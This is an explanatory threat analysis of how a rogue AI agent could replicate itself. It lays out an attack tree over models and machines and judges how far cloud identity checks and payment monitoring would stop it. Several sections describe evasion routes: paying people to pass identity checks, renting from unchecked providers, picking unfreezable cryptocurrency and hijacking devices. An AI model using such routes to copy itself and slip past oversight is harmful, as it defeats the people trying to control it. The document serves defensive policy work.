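These three cuts are minimal, meaning that removing any leaf from one of them reopens a route. Every other cut contains at least one of the three.

Both machine-side cuts include h and d, although each appears in only three attacks, fewer than any other leaf. A defender who somehow ended all renting by rogue agents would block 12 of the 18 attacks, but an agent able to break into a server would be unaffected.

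### Leaves that do not fit together

Multiplying three by six assumes that every model runs on every machine. Some pairs fit badly, mostly because of size.

A model's parameters are the numbers in its weights. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, a model with 122 billion parameters takes up about 122 gigabytes. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a model with 27 billion parameters on one. A cheap television box has a few gigabytes of memory. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists models with up to a trillion parameters, which would take up about 1,000 gigabytes in the same format.

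The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, but there is little reason to think they are small enough for household devices. The attack {w1, d}, running a stolen frontier model on hijacked televisions, is therefore impractical today. Size is much less of an obstacle on servers. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, because frontier models are small relative to such clusters.

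For open-weight models on devices, {w2, d}, the difficulty is finding one that is both small enough and capable enough. In Anthropic's October 2026 tests, a model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of nine types of hardware, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. But models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps without reliably completing the sequence. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed it, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the same series, has 355 billion parameters, according to Huang and colleagues.

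This gap can close in two ways. Small models can get better, and Anthropic projected that they would be capable enough by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. The agent can also pool devices. Anthropic got 15 inexpensive television boxes to run a relatively large model together, though slowly.

Pooling devices may not satisfy the root of the tree. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, objected in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that splitting a model across devices is "not full propagation", because no single device receives a complete copy. He expects a real network of this kind to put a small coordinating program on each device, which would take instructions from elsewhere. The reference tree treats a group of devices running one model as one machine, so fifteen hijacked boxes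 count as one copy. Losing a few of them might stop it.

The pair {w3, d} has no such problem, because the model runs in somebody else's data centre and the device only has to run a small program.

The tree still includes {w1, d} for two reasons. First, hardware improves and models get more efficient, so a pair that an analyst deletes this year may be practical later. Second, deleting the pair would leave all three cuts in place. With 17 attacks left, a defender who wants to deny the agent every machine must still block d, because {w2, d} and {w3, d} remain. The deletion would only add two longer cuts, such as {w2, w3, r, u, h}, which leaves open only the route of running a stolen model on household devices.

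### What the tree says nothing about: time

The tree can show whether a copy can start, but not how long it lasts or how soon the next one follows.

Two attacks that look equally simple on the tree can spread at very different speeds. In one of Air and colleagues' experiments, an agent spread through three prepared servers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that parts of the process could take days on low-powered household hardware. A slow network can still grow if new copies appear faster than old ones disappear.

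The leaves also differ in whether the agent has to achieve them once or keep achieving them. Rent is due every month, so f or e must keep producing money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* has the agent keep reserves for bad months. A hosted model works only until the company cancels the account, but weights are a file, and an agent that has them can give them to every later copy at no further cost.

The cut {w1, w2, w3} therefore closes the root only before the first theft or download. Afterwards the agent permanently has a model, so blocking those leaves does nothing against it, and only the two machine-side cuts remain.

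### How practitioners build such a tree

The reference tree starts from a general idea of what an agent needs, whereas professional analysts usually start from a particular system. MATRA, the method that Van hamme and colleagues propose for assessing AI agents, has four stages. The analyst first maps the system, including where data flows and where trusted parts meet untrusted ones. The owner then rates how much harm would follow if someone leaked, altered or disabled each asset. The most serious outcomes become the roots of attack trees, and the analyst then rates the risk on each tree.

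Building a tree takes three steps of its own:

1. Split the bad outcome into objectives that the attacker must achieve together.
2. For each objective, choose techniques from public catalogues of attacks on AI systems, such as those of the security organisations OWASP and MITRE.
3. For each technique, find the concrete openings in this system, such as an inbox that accepts messages from strangers.

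The case study involves a developer who runs a booking website and lets OpenClaw answer customers' e-mails, with access to the customer database. It lists nine bad outcomes, eight of them rated high-impact. In one, a malicious customer obtains other customers' records. Two objectives must be met for this to happen. The attacker has to plant instructions that the agent will follow, and the agent has to send the data out.

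An obvious defense is a sandbox, a sealed environment that prevents the agent's commands from reaching the internet. On the tree, it blocks one way of sending data out. But the e-mail tool and the chat program both run outside the sandbox, and the chat program can leak data by automatically loading an image from a web address. The sandbox therefore leaves the risk at 9, the highest score on the scale.

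The score falls to 3 when the developer restricts whom the agent can e-mail and cleans web addresses in its chat messages. Planting instructions is as easy as before, since the agent's job is to read e-mails from customers. But the attacker must achieve both objectives, so blocking the second is enough.

The scores use the highest likelihood at each OR node and the lowest at each AND node. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely routes interact, so they look at all the open routes together as well as the easiest one.

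In MATRA's terms, MODEL and MACHINES are objectives and the nine leaves are techniques. The reference tree leaves out the third step, concrete openings, because these would be individual companies, accounts and devices. A cloud provider using the tree would have to add the openings in its own systems. MATRA also keeps only combinations that are viable in the system under study, so an analyst following it strictly would delete {w1, d}.

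### Looking for missing routes

MATRA's trees, like Schneier's, can still miss a route that nobody thought of. Checking the tree against a separate model of the system can reveal such routes. *Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) does this for a building with two rooms, two locked doors, a window, a camera and a safe. It describes the building as a list of possible states, such as where the intruder is and whether the camera is on, and the moves between them. Each node of the tree then gets a precise starting state and finishing state instead of a short name. An analyst can then test whether the tree lacks a route that the building allows, or includes one that the building doesn't allow.

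The precise labels are useful even without the formal check. With the label "Enter the second room", it is unclear whether the intruder already has a key. "Get a model" is ambiguous in the same way, since an agent that already has its weights starts in a different state than one that uses a hosted model.

Software can also generate the routes. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) do this in *ATAG* for applications made of several AI agents. They list facts about the application, such as which agent can send data to which, and add rules for what an attacker can do next. A program then works out the possible chains of steps. They tried it on a trip planner and an automatic e-mail responder. But the program can find only routes that follow from its facts and rules, which somebody still has to come up with. Audinot and colleagues found fully automatic generation of attack trees impossible in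 practice because real systems are too complex.

Nobody has a state-by-state model of the world's cloud companies, payment systems and household devices, so the best available check on the reference tree is to compare it with lists that other people drew up for other purposes. According to Cybernews, Anthropic's researchers imagine three forms of replication: a slow network on insecure devices, a skilled hacker that breaks into data centres, and a model that scams people out of computing credits. All three fit the tree, respectively as d, h, and renting with f.

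Other lists expose gaps in the tree. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, a forum post by a cybersecurity practitioner, includes hiring or persuading people to help. The tree already has a place for a helper who passes an identity check for the agent, as a counter-attack against the countermeasure on r. A helper who knowingly runs a copy on a home computer could arguably count as an operator, which would put the case outside the root. If not, the case is a tenth leaf under MACHINES. It adds three attacks, for a total of 21, and both machine-side cuts need one more leaf.

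In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, the agent pays for a hosted model with its own money. The tree also lacks this route, since w3 covers only somebody else's account. If it were added, blocking w1, w2 and w3 would no longer close MODEL. The defender would also have to block the new route, either directly or by cutting off both kinds of money.

Because of gaps like these, a cut on this tree may leave other routes open and need more leaves to close them. But the gaps can't overturn the finding that no single leaf is a cut. Adding missing alternatives leaves the existing routes in place, so any set of leaves that closes every route on the larger tree also closes every route on the smaller one, and no single leaf does that.

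The tree leaves out at least two steps that every route needs, each of which would be a cut by itself. One is getting the model to run once the agent has a machine. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. The tree omits this step because it depends mainly on the agent's own skill, which none of the four countermeasures reduces.

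The other missing requirement is motive, since an agent has to try to copy itself before any of the leaves matter. Huang and colleagues score the risk of losing control of a model by multiplying its motive, capability and ability to evade monitoring, so the score is zero if any of the three is zero. Training that reliably removed the motive would belong at the root of the tree, but anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can try to undo that training. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that there is "nothing robust so far" to keep such a model from acting as a worm.

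## How much would identity checks at cloud providers stop?

An identity check establishes who a customer is before a cloud provider rents them a machine. On the reference tree, this countermeasure belongs on leaf r, renting from a provider that checks identity. Six of the 18 minimal attacks use r, so even a check that no agent could pass would leave 12 open. The agent could still rent from a provider that doesn't check (u), break into a server (h) or take over household devices (d).

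A law requiring every provider in the world to run such a check would do more. It would remove every provider from u, closing the whole renting branch and leaving only h and d. Leaf h includes taking over another party's cloud account. A check at sign-up would not prevent this, because the login is stolen after the provider has verified a real customer.

How much the countermeasure achieves therefore depends on how many providers apply it and how hard the check is to pass.

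### What a provider would ask

The US Commerce Department described such a check in detail in a rule it proposed in January 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the text as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The rule would cover American companies that offer basic computing resources, from a share of one server to a whole machine, through either paid accounts or free trials.

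Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect:

- the customer's legal name, street address, e-mail address and telephone number
- the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet
- the internet addresses from which anyone uses or manages the account, with dates and times.

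The provider would keep collecting the last item after the account opens, because it only makes sense as a running record. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify anyone who substantially controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. It would then verify all this with documents, by other means, or both. For customers it still couldn't identify, the provider would need written procedures for refusing the account, restricting it in the meantime, or closing it.

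American customers are exempt. The provider has to make a reasonable effort to confirm that a customer who claims to be American really is, but after that the rule doesn't apply to the account. An agent using an American's identity would have to pass only this check.

The rule also lets a provider replace the identity check with an abuse-detection program, if Commerce approves it. The provider would look for "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, or a complaint from a victim of identity theft. It could respond by contacting the customer, accepting only certain kinds of payment, or closing the account. This may be the better defense against a rogue agent, because it also covers activity after the account opens.

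The provider would usually tell nobody about a particular customer. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, in case the police asked for them. Once a year it would report to Commerce on how its checks work and how many foreign customers it had failed to verify. It would have to report an individual customer only if it knew that a foreign person was using its machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It would then have 15 days to do so. The rule defines training as a process in which a model learns from data, so the provider would not have to report an agent that rented two processors to run a model it had downloaded.

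### The rules in December 2026

In October 2023, shortly before Commerce's proposal, the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying banks' "know your customer" rules to AI computing. The US government would require computing providers to identify their customers and report high-risk ones, which would give it advance notice of frontier models and help close gaps in its export controls. The rules would apply only above a threshold of computing power, to spare customers who weren't developing frontier models. An agent running one or two copies of itself would be well below any such threshold.

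Later American proposals have the same focus on foreign rivals and large-scale computing.

| Measure | State in December 2026 | Customers it singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's proposed rule, January 2024 | Apparently never made final | Foreign customers, especially those training large models |
| Draft bill on cloud identity checks, January 2026 | Not law | Foreign customers, especially those linked to listed foreign entities |
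| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Foreign users of export-controlled technology |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Not law | Customers linked to US adversaries |
| Commerce's rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | In force | Companies based in China and certain other countries that use a lot of computing power |

The rule proposed in 2024 seems to have stalled. It was meant to carry out two presidential orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks launched from rented servers and one from 2023 on AI, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal that March, and there is no sign that Commerce has finalized it since.

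Later bills also suggest that the rule never took effect. A draft from January 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would order Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, which would hardly be necessary if Commerce already required it. The companies would also have to notify the intelligence agencies when a customer had links to a "specified foreign entity", a category defined in tax law that does not include rogue agents.

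The draft's sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, introduced a milder bill in June. His office's press release, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), describes the bill as allowing cloud companies to report suspected misuse voluntarily. In the same release, his co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, says it will require companies to verify their users' identities. The official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) supports Gottheimer's description, calling it a bill "to provide for exceptions for notifications" to the government.

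The Remote Access Security Act has the most support. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as the trade lawyer Scott Wise (2026) reports. American law restricts shipping advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. The Act would let Commerce regulate this remote use. It wouldn't itself require identity checks. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that Commerce would first have to decide which technologies to cover and who needs a licence. One of the bill's supporters argues in FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that closing the gap requires cloud companies to check their customers. The Act had still not become law after Commerce's November rule came out, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional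 push to curb China's access to AI chips*, and several lawmakers wanted to attach it and similar proposals to the annual defence bill.

Commerce has meanwhile acted without the new law by attaching conditions to chip exports. The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that Commerce expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. A data centre's refusal to provide enough information counts as a red flag.

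This customer check is already in force and reaches data centres outside the United States. But it checks only whether a company from China or another embargoed country is behind the customer. It also applies only above a threshold, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Air and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.5-122B used two processors of that size per copy, so 375 such copies would fit under the threshold.

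None of the five measures would make a provider notice an agent that rents a few machines to run a model. The two that require identity checks might hinder it, since it would have to give someone's name to open an account. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, goes further by requiring real names from domestic as well as foreign users of services such as internet access and domain registration. A similar rule for rented machines would at least apply to every agent that tried to rent one.

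### Paying a person to pass the check

Identity checks usually rely on a document and a face. ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet* points out that an AI agent has neither, and so fails every face check "by definition". This suggests that a rogue agent would find the checks harder to pass than a human fraudster would, though it could pay a person to pass them on its behalf.

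Adding this to the reference tree takes one more level under r, plus the provider's answer.

- r: rent from a provider that checks identity (attack)
  - *countermeasure:* c, check who opens the account (defense)
    - *counter-attack:* p, pay a person to pass the check (attack)
      - *countermeasure:* v, keep checking who uses the account (defense)

The agent gets its machine when this is true:

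r AND NOT (c AND NOT (p AND NOT v))

A provider under r always runs the check, so c is always true and the formula simplifies to r AND p AND NOT v. The agent needs a willing person, and the provider must fail to catch the account later. If the provider never reviews the account again, an attack such as {w2, r, e} becomes {w2, r, e, p}. The new step costs money, but the agent already needs money to pay the rent.

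In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an investigation by the journalist Francis Cheng that makes it easier to estimate how much money it takes to hire people to open accounts and pass identity checks. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so resellers there pay Indonesians to open accounts, buy subscriptions and complete identity checks for Chinese customers. One 24-year-old woman earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, for registering an account and buying a subscription with an e-mail address and payment card that the brokers supplied. A student recruited about 20 other people. Each completed job paid about $3. She kept a little over $1, and the recruit got the rest.

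Neither woman knew who would use the accounts. The first dealt with her brokers only by text, so she couldn't have told whether they were human.

The buyers in Cheng's report are people, and the company they deceive sells access to a model rather than renting out machines. An account that a stranger has opened for a hosted model is w3 on the reference tree, so the report is direct evidence about w3. It is only suggestive about r, because a cloud provider may check its customers more strictly or in other ways. The same trade could probably move to cloud accounts, though, since some of the brokers had previously arranged checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, and one said that mostly the same people overseas did the work for Claude accounts.

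An agent that bought from a reseller would pay more than the worker receives. Cheng found offers of help with Claude's identity check from 65 yuan (about $10), and one shop charged $20. Whether this is expensive depends on how long the account survives. If a suitable machine costs $5 an hour and passing the check costs $20, the check adds the equivalent of four hours' rental.

| The account lasts | Cost of the check per hour of use | Total cost per hour |
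|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $0.03 | $5.03 |
| 1 day | $0.83 | $5.83 |
| 1 hour | $20.00 | $25.00 |

An identity check adds less than 1% to the agent's costs if the provider never looks at the account again, but multiplies them by five if the provider closes the account within the hour. A stricter initial check that doubled the resellers' price would matter much less than closing accounts quickly.

Some people who buy Claude accounts lose them. One seller warned customers that Anthropic might ban an account immediately after it passed the identity check, and offered no refund. A Chinese software founder estimated that he had lost nearly 20 accounts, some of which he had opened himself. A researcher paid about $190 for an account and never got into it. These losses raise the real price of a working account above the advertised price, but the size of the increase is unknown because Cheng found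 no data on how long rented accounts usually last.

The unchecked providers also limit how much a check can add to the agent's costs. If the agent can rent from one of them for $6 an hour, it will do that rather than pay $25 at a checked provider. The check then raises its costs by $1 an hour, from $5 to $6, however well it works.

### Checking again later

A provider can keep checking (v) by repeating the face check at intervals, or when the payment details or the user's location change. The 2024 proposal includes periodic verification of this kind. A repeat check works best if the person who passed the first one can no longer be found. Some of the people in Cheng's report are still available, because the seller rents the account out and the person who registered it can still use it. The agent might then pay another few dollars for a second face check, and be delayed while it finds that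 person.

The provider also can't simply look for accounts that software operates, because ordinary businesses authorise AI agents to buy things for them. ITPro's article about such businesses argues that sellers should ask whose authority an agent is acting on and whether that authority still holds. A cloud provider could likewise tie every agent to a person who is responsible for what it does and must renew its permission periodically. A paid stranger could give that permission too, but would have to accept responsibility for the agent, which might be harder to buy for a dollar or two than a single face scan.

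### What a weak check can still do

An identity check that an agent can pass for $20 won't keep it from getting its first machine. The check could still help people find the agent and slow its growth.

If investigators find a rogue copy on a rented server, and the provider has kept the records described in the 2024 proposal, they can search for other accounts that share its payment card, cryptocurrency wallet or internet address. This works even if the account is in the name of a student in Indonesia who has never heard of the agent. It works less well if the agent changes all of these details for every account. The student may not be able to help investigators either, since the recruits in Cheng's report didn't know whom they were working for. The provider can still shut down the account that was found.

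According to Gottheimer's office, the law generally prohibits American providers from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, even when they suspect misuse. The Cloud Security Act would relax this for customers linked to US adversaries. That exception might not cover a rogue agent with no known connection to any country, so a provider that spotted one could be unsure whom it was allowed to tell.

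Face checks slow an agent's growth because each one needs a person who is awake and willing, whereas software can otherwise copy itself without waiting for anyone. They have this effect only if the provider also limits what each account can rent, since without a limit one recruit is enough for any number of copies. If a new account can rent only two processors and each copy needs two, 100 copies require 100 recruits. At $20 each, the recruits would cost $2,000, which a well-funded agent could afford, but using them would give providers 100 chances to notice something odd. The limit wouldn't stop a determined buyer, since one of Cheng's brokers already takes bulk orders.

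Checks at the largest providers could also limit the total number of rented copies, even if many small companies never check anyone. An agent needs only one provider that doesn't check identities to start a copy, but it can't rent more machines there than the provider has. How much this helps depends on how many suitable processors such providers own, which no public register records.

### Privacy, cost and the providers left out

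The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against broad identity checks in AI. It doubts several of the assumptions behind them, including that companies can tell dangerous customers from harmless ones, that the records will lead to enforcement, and that nobody will misuse them.

It compares the idea with American banking law, which requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. By Cato's figures, the reporting regime cost $59 billion in a single year and produced 28 million reports, but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, or about one per 100,000 reports. These figures somewhat understate the reports' value, because they leave out investigations by other agencies and any crime that the rules deterred. But a cloud rule could easily have similarly poor results, since a rogue agent running a language model on two processors would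 look much like a small company doing the same.

Customers with something to hide also adapt. People split their cash deposits to stay below $10,000, and Cato expects AI users to spread their work across accounts and providers or to run open-weight models on their own hardware. Cato concludes that the checks would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". The trade in Claude accounts supports this conclusion, at least for people who can spend $20.

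The privacy objection is mainly about AI companies that would have to record what their customers do. In Cato's example, a laboratory asks a business about its cybersecurity work. Answers from thousands of customers would show which firms are testing which systems and where the weaknesses are, and a thief could use them as a list of targets. A cloud provider that collects only names, addresses and payment details would hold less sensitive information. But the closer checks that would be most effective against an agent, such as watching how customers use their machines, would also reveal the most about honest customers. Stolen identity records might also help an agent pass checks elsewhere.

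Cato accepts identity checks in narrow cases, such as when a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. It warns that broader rules could drive users to foreign services and open-weight models. In the cloud market, that shift would give the providers under u more income and more customers, including some who have done nothing wrong but don't want to hand over their documents.

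Resellers, companies that buy computing in bulk and rent it on, are another weak point, because the provider that owns the machines may never deal with the final user. The 2024 proposal would require American providers to make sure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks, and to end the relationship within 30 days if they knew that a reseller hadn't fixed its failings. But the proposal covers only services that an American owns or that operate in the United States. A foreign company with its own machines abroad would be free to rent them to anyone, and an agent would need only one that accepted its money.

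## Could payment monitoring starve a rogue agent of money?

Every provider wants to be paid, including those that never ask who a customer is. Renting is an AND node that fails without payment, so if payment firms could block both kinds of money on the reference tree, an agent could not rent from providers with or without identity checks. That would stop 12 of the 18 minimal attacks, twice as many as a perfect identity check at the providers that run one.

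The other six would stay open, because an agent that hijacks servers (h) or household devices (d) leaves the owner to pay for the hardware and electricity.

If only one kind of money is blocked, an agent can still rent compute with another kind. This matters because payment firms mostly look for stolen money. Fraud (f) usually has a victim who complains, but nobody complains about money that an agent earned or received as a gift (e).

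### Who can stop a payment

The agent also has a choice of payment systems, and a different party controls each one.

| How the agent pays | Who can stop the payment | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Card or bank transfer | The bank or card company | Within seconds, if its software flags the payment |
| Cryptocurrency held at an exchange | The exchange | At once, because the exchange holds the coins |
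| Stablecoins in the agent's own wallet | The company that issues them | Minutes to hours after someone identifies the wallet |
| Bitcoin or ether in the agent's own wallet | Usually nobody | Not applicable |

Banks use software that compares each payment with the customer's usual behaviour and with known patterns of fraud. The software can decline a card payment immediately or pass a doubtful case to an analyst. If the analyst suspects a crime, the bank sends the government a suspicious activity report. US rules generally give the bank 30 days to file the report, or 60 if it can't name a suspect, and the report doesn't itself stop any payment. An agent that had paid a month's rent in advance might have reached the end of that month by then.

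There is a similar delay with stolen cards. The cardholder notices the charge and disputes it, and the bank takes the money back from the cloud provider, often weeks later. By then the agent has already used the machine. The provider loses the rent, so it has its own reason to screen cards.

A crypto exchange holds coins for its customers. In most large markets it must check their identities, and it can freeze an account without anyone's permission. Exchanges also have to follow the "travel rule", a standard from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. The exchange that sends a payment must give the names of the sender and the recipient to the exchange that receives it. The standard lets countries exempt transfers below $1,000 from the full requirements, and the US threshold is $3,000. The rule helps investigators follow money between two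 exchanges, but it helps much less when coins go to a private wallet, because there may be no company at the other end to receive the names.

Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies whose issuers keep them at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The issuer can block a wallet anywhere in the world from moving its tokens, but somebody has to tell the issuer which wallet to block. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so if a provider accepts them directly, the agent can pay from its own wallet without going through another company that could refuse the payment.

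An agent could rent computers without making a payment. Anthropic's researchers imagine one form of replication in which an agent tricks someone out of computing credits. Those credits are a balance that the cloud provider already holds, so payment firms would see nothing unusual, and only the provider could stop the agent from spending them.

Even a bank that sees every payment would struggle to pick out a rogue agent. Suppose 10 in every million customers are rogue agents, and the bank's software catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. For every million customers, it would flag about 10 agents and 10,000 honest customers. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the target is rare, and it makes automatic blocking hard to justify. The bank could ask everyone it flagged for more information, but this would burden the honest customers, and an agent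 might answer convincingly.

### When the customer is software

Banks designed their identity checks for people, but people now let AI agents shop with their cards or accounts. The bank checked the owner when the account opened, but it may know nothing about what the owner has allowed the agent to buy. If a rogue agent gets into such an account, its payments will appear to come from a verified customer.

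"Know your agent" schemes check an agent's authority as well as its owner's identity. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in 2025, the owner signs a digital "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy and within what limits. Suppose the owner has signed a mandate for running shoes under $100, and a rogue agent uses the account to rent a server. The identity check passes, because the account belongs to the owner. But the mandate doesn't cover a server, so a firm that checks it can refuse the payment.

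Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from 2025, helps shops tell approved agents from other automated visitors. An approved agent signs its messages with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against a register.

A rogue agent can avoid both schemes by typing a stolen card number into the payment form, as a person would. Mandates stop this only if the seller or the bank refuses payments that have neither a mandate nor fresh proof that a person is present. Many European card payments already require such proof, for example through the cardholder's banking app, so a thief needs access to the phone as well as the card number.

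Other developers are making it easier for software to pay without an account. In 2025, the crypto company Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets a program pay a website directly, usually in stablecoins. This would be as convenient for a rogue agent as it is for legitimate agents that make many tiny purchases. The stablecoin issuer could still freeze the coins, but only after learning that something was wrong.

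### What one copy costs

The amount of money payment firms would have to miss depends on what the agent pays to rent processors. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October 2026 prices for an hour on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory: $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and a median advertised price of $3.53. The table uses the lower price.

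| Size of the copy's model | H100s | Rent per day | Rent per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 1 | $66 | $1,973 |
| 122 billion | 2 | $132 | $3,946 |
| 355 billion | 8 | $526 | $15,782 |
| 1 trillion | 16 | $1,052 | $31,565 |

The first two rows use the processor counts from Air and colleagues' replication tests. The other rows assume one byte per parameter and round up to whole servers of eight processors. At the median advertised price, every cost in the table would be 29% higher.

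A patient agent could pay much less. On 3 December, the cheapest listing in *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index*, a price-comparison page, was a processor with 192 gigabytes of memory for $0.50 an hour. The model with 122 billion parameters would fit in that memory and cost $360 a month to run, if the offer lasted and the software worked on that make of processor. A single copy needs only a small group of processors. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that Elon Musk, whose company rents processors on a very large scale, said prices were falling for small groups with slow connections and rising for large, well-connected ones.

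These sums are too small to stand out. A daily payment of $132 is well below the travel rule's thresholds. Even a full month's rent for the two-processor copy is under $5,000, the usual amount above which US banks must report suspicious transactions. Banks may still report smaller transactions, however, and must add up related payments.

They are also within reach of an agent that has never stolen anything. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media following. Truth Terminal had a human operator, so it wasn't a rogue agent. But the gift was legal, and at the October price it would pay to run a two-processor copy for just over a year.

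### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) calls it the largest crypto theft on record and traces the transfers across ten blockchains, the public ledgers that record who holds which coins. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies involvement. The thieves were people, but the case is a good test of payment monitoring because Binance noticed quickly and the authorities gave the theft unusual attention.

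| Time after the theft | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 20 minutes | The thieves had moved most of the money out of Binance |
| Within an hour | The stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle had frozen $2.4 billion |
| 2 days | The FBI published the thieves' wallet addresses and asked crypto firms to block them |
| 2 weeks | US authorities had court approval to seize or restrain $1.2 billion |
| 25 days | The Justice Department began forfeiture proceedings for $1.1 billion |
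| About 5 weeks | Binance got its first $27.8 million back |

The first freezes came even sooner than the table suggests. A Secret Service official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) says investigators identified and froze funds "within minutes of the hack". Court approval took longer, and The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026) reports that it covered less than half of what issuers and the authorities had frozen by then.

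Getting money back takes several more steps. A former prosecutor explains in CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* that the police need a warrant to move frozen coins into a government account, and then a court has to agree that the coins came from the crime. An investigator told CBS News that recovering $10.5 million in another case took 14 months. Binance got back the first $27.8 million, about 0.4% of its loss, before this process finished, because the company that issues the stablecoin could transfer frozen tokens without the holder's consent, according to Jeong in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*.

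Against a rogue agent, payment monitoring should be judged by how much money it freezes rather than how much victims recover, because an agent can't pay rent with frozen coins. By early November, issuers and others had frozen $2.85 billion, or about 45% of the total, mostly within the first hour. This is an impressive result for a system spread over many companies.

However, the 45% mainly reflects which coins Binance happened to hold. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that nearly all of the first $2.7 billion frozen was in stablecoins. The thieves kept more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, which no issuer could freeze. As a small exception, the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze 8,426 ether there. An agent that could choose its coins would probably avoid stablecoins, unless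 its provider insisted on them.

Investigators could still trace much of the unfrozen money. By 6 November, the blockchain analysts Elliptic had followed it through more than 20,000 wallets and 65,000 transactions, according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026). But tracing a transfer doesn't stop it. A court in Abu Dhabi issued a worldwide freezing order, which covers coins held at exchanges but can't prevent transfers from the thieves' own wallets, according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*.

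The FBI's request to block the thieves' addresses also had limited effect. One recipient was THORChain, which swaps one cryptocurrency for another without checking identities and runs on about 100 computers in many countries. By late November, more than $600 million of the stolen money had passed through it, although some may have gone through more than once. Howcroft adds in *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* that another $342 million went through a "coinjoin" service, which combines coins from many people in a single transaction so that outsiders can't easily tell whose coins went where.

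Elliptic found that the laundering was clearly automated but saw no sign of an AI agent making decisions. A rogue agent could presumably use the same kind of software.

Monitoring did slow the thieves at the last step, turning coins into ordinary money. On 6 November Elliptic estimated that they had cashed out only a "negligible amount". Two weeks later it still found little evidence of cashing out, and about $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the theft.

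A rogue agent needs only a provider that accepts its coins, so it could skip converting them into money that buys ordinary goods, the step that has held up North Korea's hackers for weeks. It could also get by on far less money. The $2.35 billion would pay to run one two-processor copy for about 49,000 years, or 49,000 copies for one year if that many machines were available. An agent that stole $630,000, one ten-thousandth as much as the hackers, and lost 45% of it to freezes could still run one copy for seven years. A theft that small would also be unlikely to have the FBI, the Secret Service and much of the crypto industry looking for the agent's wallet within an hour.

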